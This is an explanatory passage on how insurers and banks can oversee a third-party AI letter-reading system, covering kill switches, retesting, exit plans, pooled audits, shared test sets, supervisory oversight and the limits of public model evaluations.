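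Many companies may not be ready for this. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop an AI model that goes wrong or to report the failure. The 72% figure should be treated with some caution because Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks and so benefits from concern about such gaps. The headline also combines two separate safeguards, since a bank might be able to switch off a chatbot within a minute but have no procedure for telling its managers, or the chatbot's provider, what went wrong. The figure also depends on which banks took part and what they counted as a kill switch, so it suggests that the gap is common but doesn't establish exactly how common.

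The corrected version should pass the retest on both poor scans and clean letters before the letter reader resumes reading poor scans. The insurer can then run a two-week trial in which the system classifies every poor scan, about 960 letters in total, and staff check each one before it joins the queue. If the new version performs as version 4.3 did in the retest, with errors on 8.3% of poor scans, staff should find about 80 mistakes. More than 100 would suggest that real scans are harder than the test material, and the insurer should keep the restriction in place.

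The manager who approves the return should record the version, the test results and the date of the next review. The insurer should also keep the manual procedure ready for a few months, since the next update could bring the fault back.

If the provider misses its repair date and the safeguards are too expensive to maintain, the insurer has to consider leaving the provider. The IAIS recommends an exit plan that states what would trigger it. The plan should name another system or a manual method, and the insurer should test the replacement on the same letters before switching. Otherwise it may pay to switch and get a system with the same fault, especially if both providers use the same developer's model.

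### Sharing the work with other customers

Small deployers can get some of the advantages of a large one by working together. The FSB mentions *pooled audits*, in which several customers use one auditor to examine their common provider. If 30 insurers share an audit that costs €90,000, each pays €3,000, and the provider has to answer the questions only once. The auditor can also see confidential material that the provider would not give to 30 companies. But the audit covers what the customers have in common, and may miss a fault that depends on one insurer's scanner. Its findings also become less reliable each time the provider updates the system.

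Shared tests are better at finding rare faults. Suppose a system fails badly on one letter in 500. An insurer that tests 300 letters has about a 45% chance of seeing the failure. If ten insurers each contribute 300 different letters, the chance is more than 99%. The shared collection would also include more kinds of handwriting, scanners and claims.

The insurers would have to replace personal data, agree on the right answers and keep commercial information such as prices out of the exchange. They would also need an independent party to hold the letters, so that no provider could train its system on them. The FSB suggests going further, with joint exercises in which institutions and AI providers rehearse a disruption. The letter reader's customers could rehearse a sudden loss of accuracy after a storm and check whether they can reach the provider's contact by phone.

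Supervisors can help because they see many deployers at once. The IAIS recommends that they monitor how many insurers depend on the same AI provider. In some jurisdictions, authorities can also designate certain service providers as critical to the financial system and supervise them directly, as the EU's DORA does for IT providers. A supervisor can ask for information that a small customer would never get, without risking the loss of the service.

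Direct supervision is most useful for problems such as outages, security weaknesses and dependence on a few large cloud companies. It will rarely help with a fault in a specialised product. Authorities are unlikely to designate the small company that sells the letter reader, although they might designate the cloud company it uses. A designated provider may serve thousands of institutions, and its supervisor can't investigate every performance drop of a few percentage points.

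### What public evaluations can and cannot show

Independent organisations also test widely used models and publish the results, which gives small deployers free information that no provider controls. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they lack the relevant fact, and leading models differ widely. This difference matters to an insurer choosing a model to answer questions about policy cover, because a confident false answer could lead a customer to give up a valid claim.

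A guessing rate is easy to misread if it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other ten, giving six wrong answers. A second model answers only 40 correctly but guesses on 5% of the other 60, giving three wrong answers and leaving 57 questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how serious a wrong answer would be and whether staff are available to handle the unanswered questions.

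The result also depends on the task. The Artificial Analysis test consists of factual questions, while the letter reader has to read an image and choose between "urgent" and "routine". A model that usually abstains on history questions it can't answer may still misread a faint date without flagging any uncertainty. If the provider's software accepts only the two labels, the model's output can't indicate uncertainty.

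Public tests also usually measure a model by itself, while the insurer bought a product that includes image processing and the provider's own instructions. The provider may run an older version of the model or use cheaper settings than the testers did. The insurer does not know which model its letter reader contains. Developers can also tune their models for well-known tests, which is harder to do for letters they have never seen.

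A deployer can use public results to decide which systems to try first and to question a provider whose model scores badly. But it still needs to test its own cases in its own software, weighting errors by how much they harm its customers. The new model in version 4.2 could have scored higher than its predecessor on every public test and still been worse at reading letters photographed by people who had only a phone.
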